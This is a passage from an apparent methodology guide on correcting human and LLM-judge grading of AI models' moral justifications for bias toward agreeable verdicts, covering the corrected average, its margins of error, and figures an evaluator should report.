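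Finally, the corrected average needs both graders who accept the verdict and graders who reject it, for every verdict. Suppose 100 graders mark a justification and only two accept its verdict. With the same standard deviation, the margin of error is about 0.4 points for the plain average and 1.4 points for the corrected one, because half of the corrected figure depends on two people. Those two may also be unusual. If nobody accepts the verdict, the corrected average can't be calculated.

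When nearly everyone rejects a verdict, adding 0.75 to every mark, the estimate from other verdicts, is likely to correct too little, because people probably hold their opinions more firmly when nearly everyone shares them. If the true penalty is 1.5, the corrected marks will still be 0.75 too low. This is the most serious gap in the method, because a model with better moral views than its graders would be most likely to defend such verdicts. Sometimes the evaluator can recruit people who accept the verdict, such as committed donors to aid agencies for the verdict on phones. Otherwise it is safer to rank the justifications for that verdict only against one another.

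Even a precise estimate of the agreement effect doesn't separate bias from reasonable doubt about a premise. Scoring validity on its own helps, because agreement should have no effect on that score.

### Figures to report

Readers can judge how far verdicts affected the scores if the evaluator publishes:

- The verdicts each model reached, and the share of graders who accepted them. For Models A and B the shares are 80 and 40 per cent, which is enough to make a reader suspicious of the averages. After training on the marks, the evaluator should also show how the model's verdicts changed.
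- The plain and corrected averages side by side. If they rank the models differently, the ranking depends on who did the grading.
- The agreement effect with its margin of error, which would be 1.5 ± 0.2 points for the 2,000 marks in the example. Where graders scored validity, support and the acceptability of premises separately, each needs its own figure.
- How often graders found planted errors and how often they reported errors in clean reasoning, both for verdicts they accepted and for verdicts they rejected.
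- The number of graders on each side of every verdict, with a separate list of verdicts that had too few on one side to correct.
- For an LLM judge, its own verdict on each issue without any argument in the prompt, and how often it gave the same verdict when asked again.
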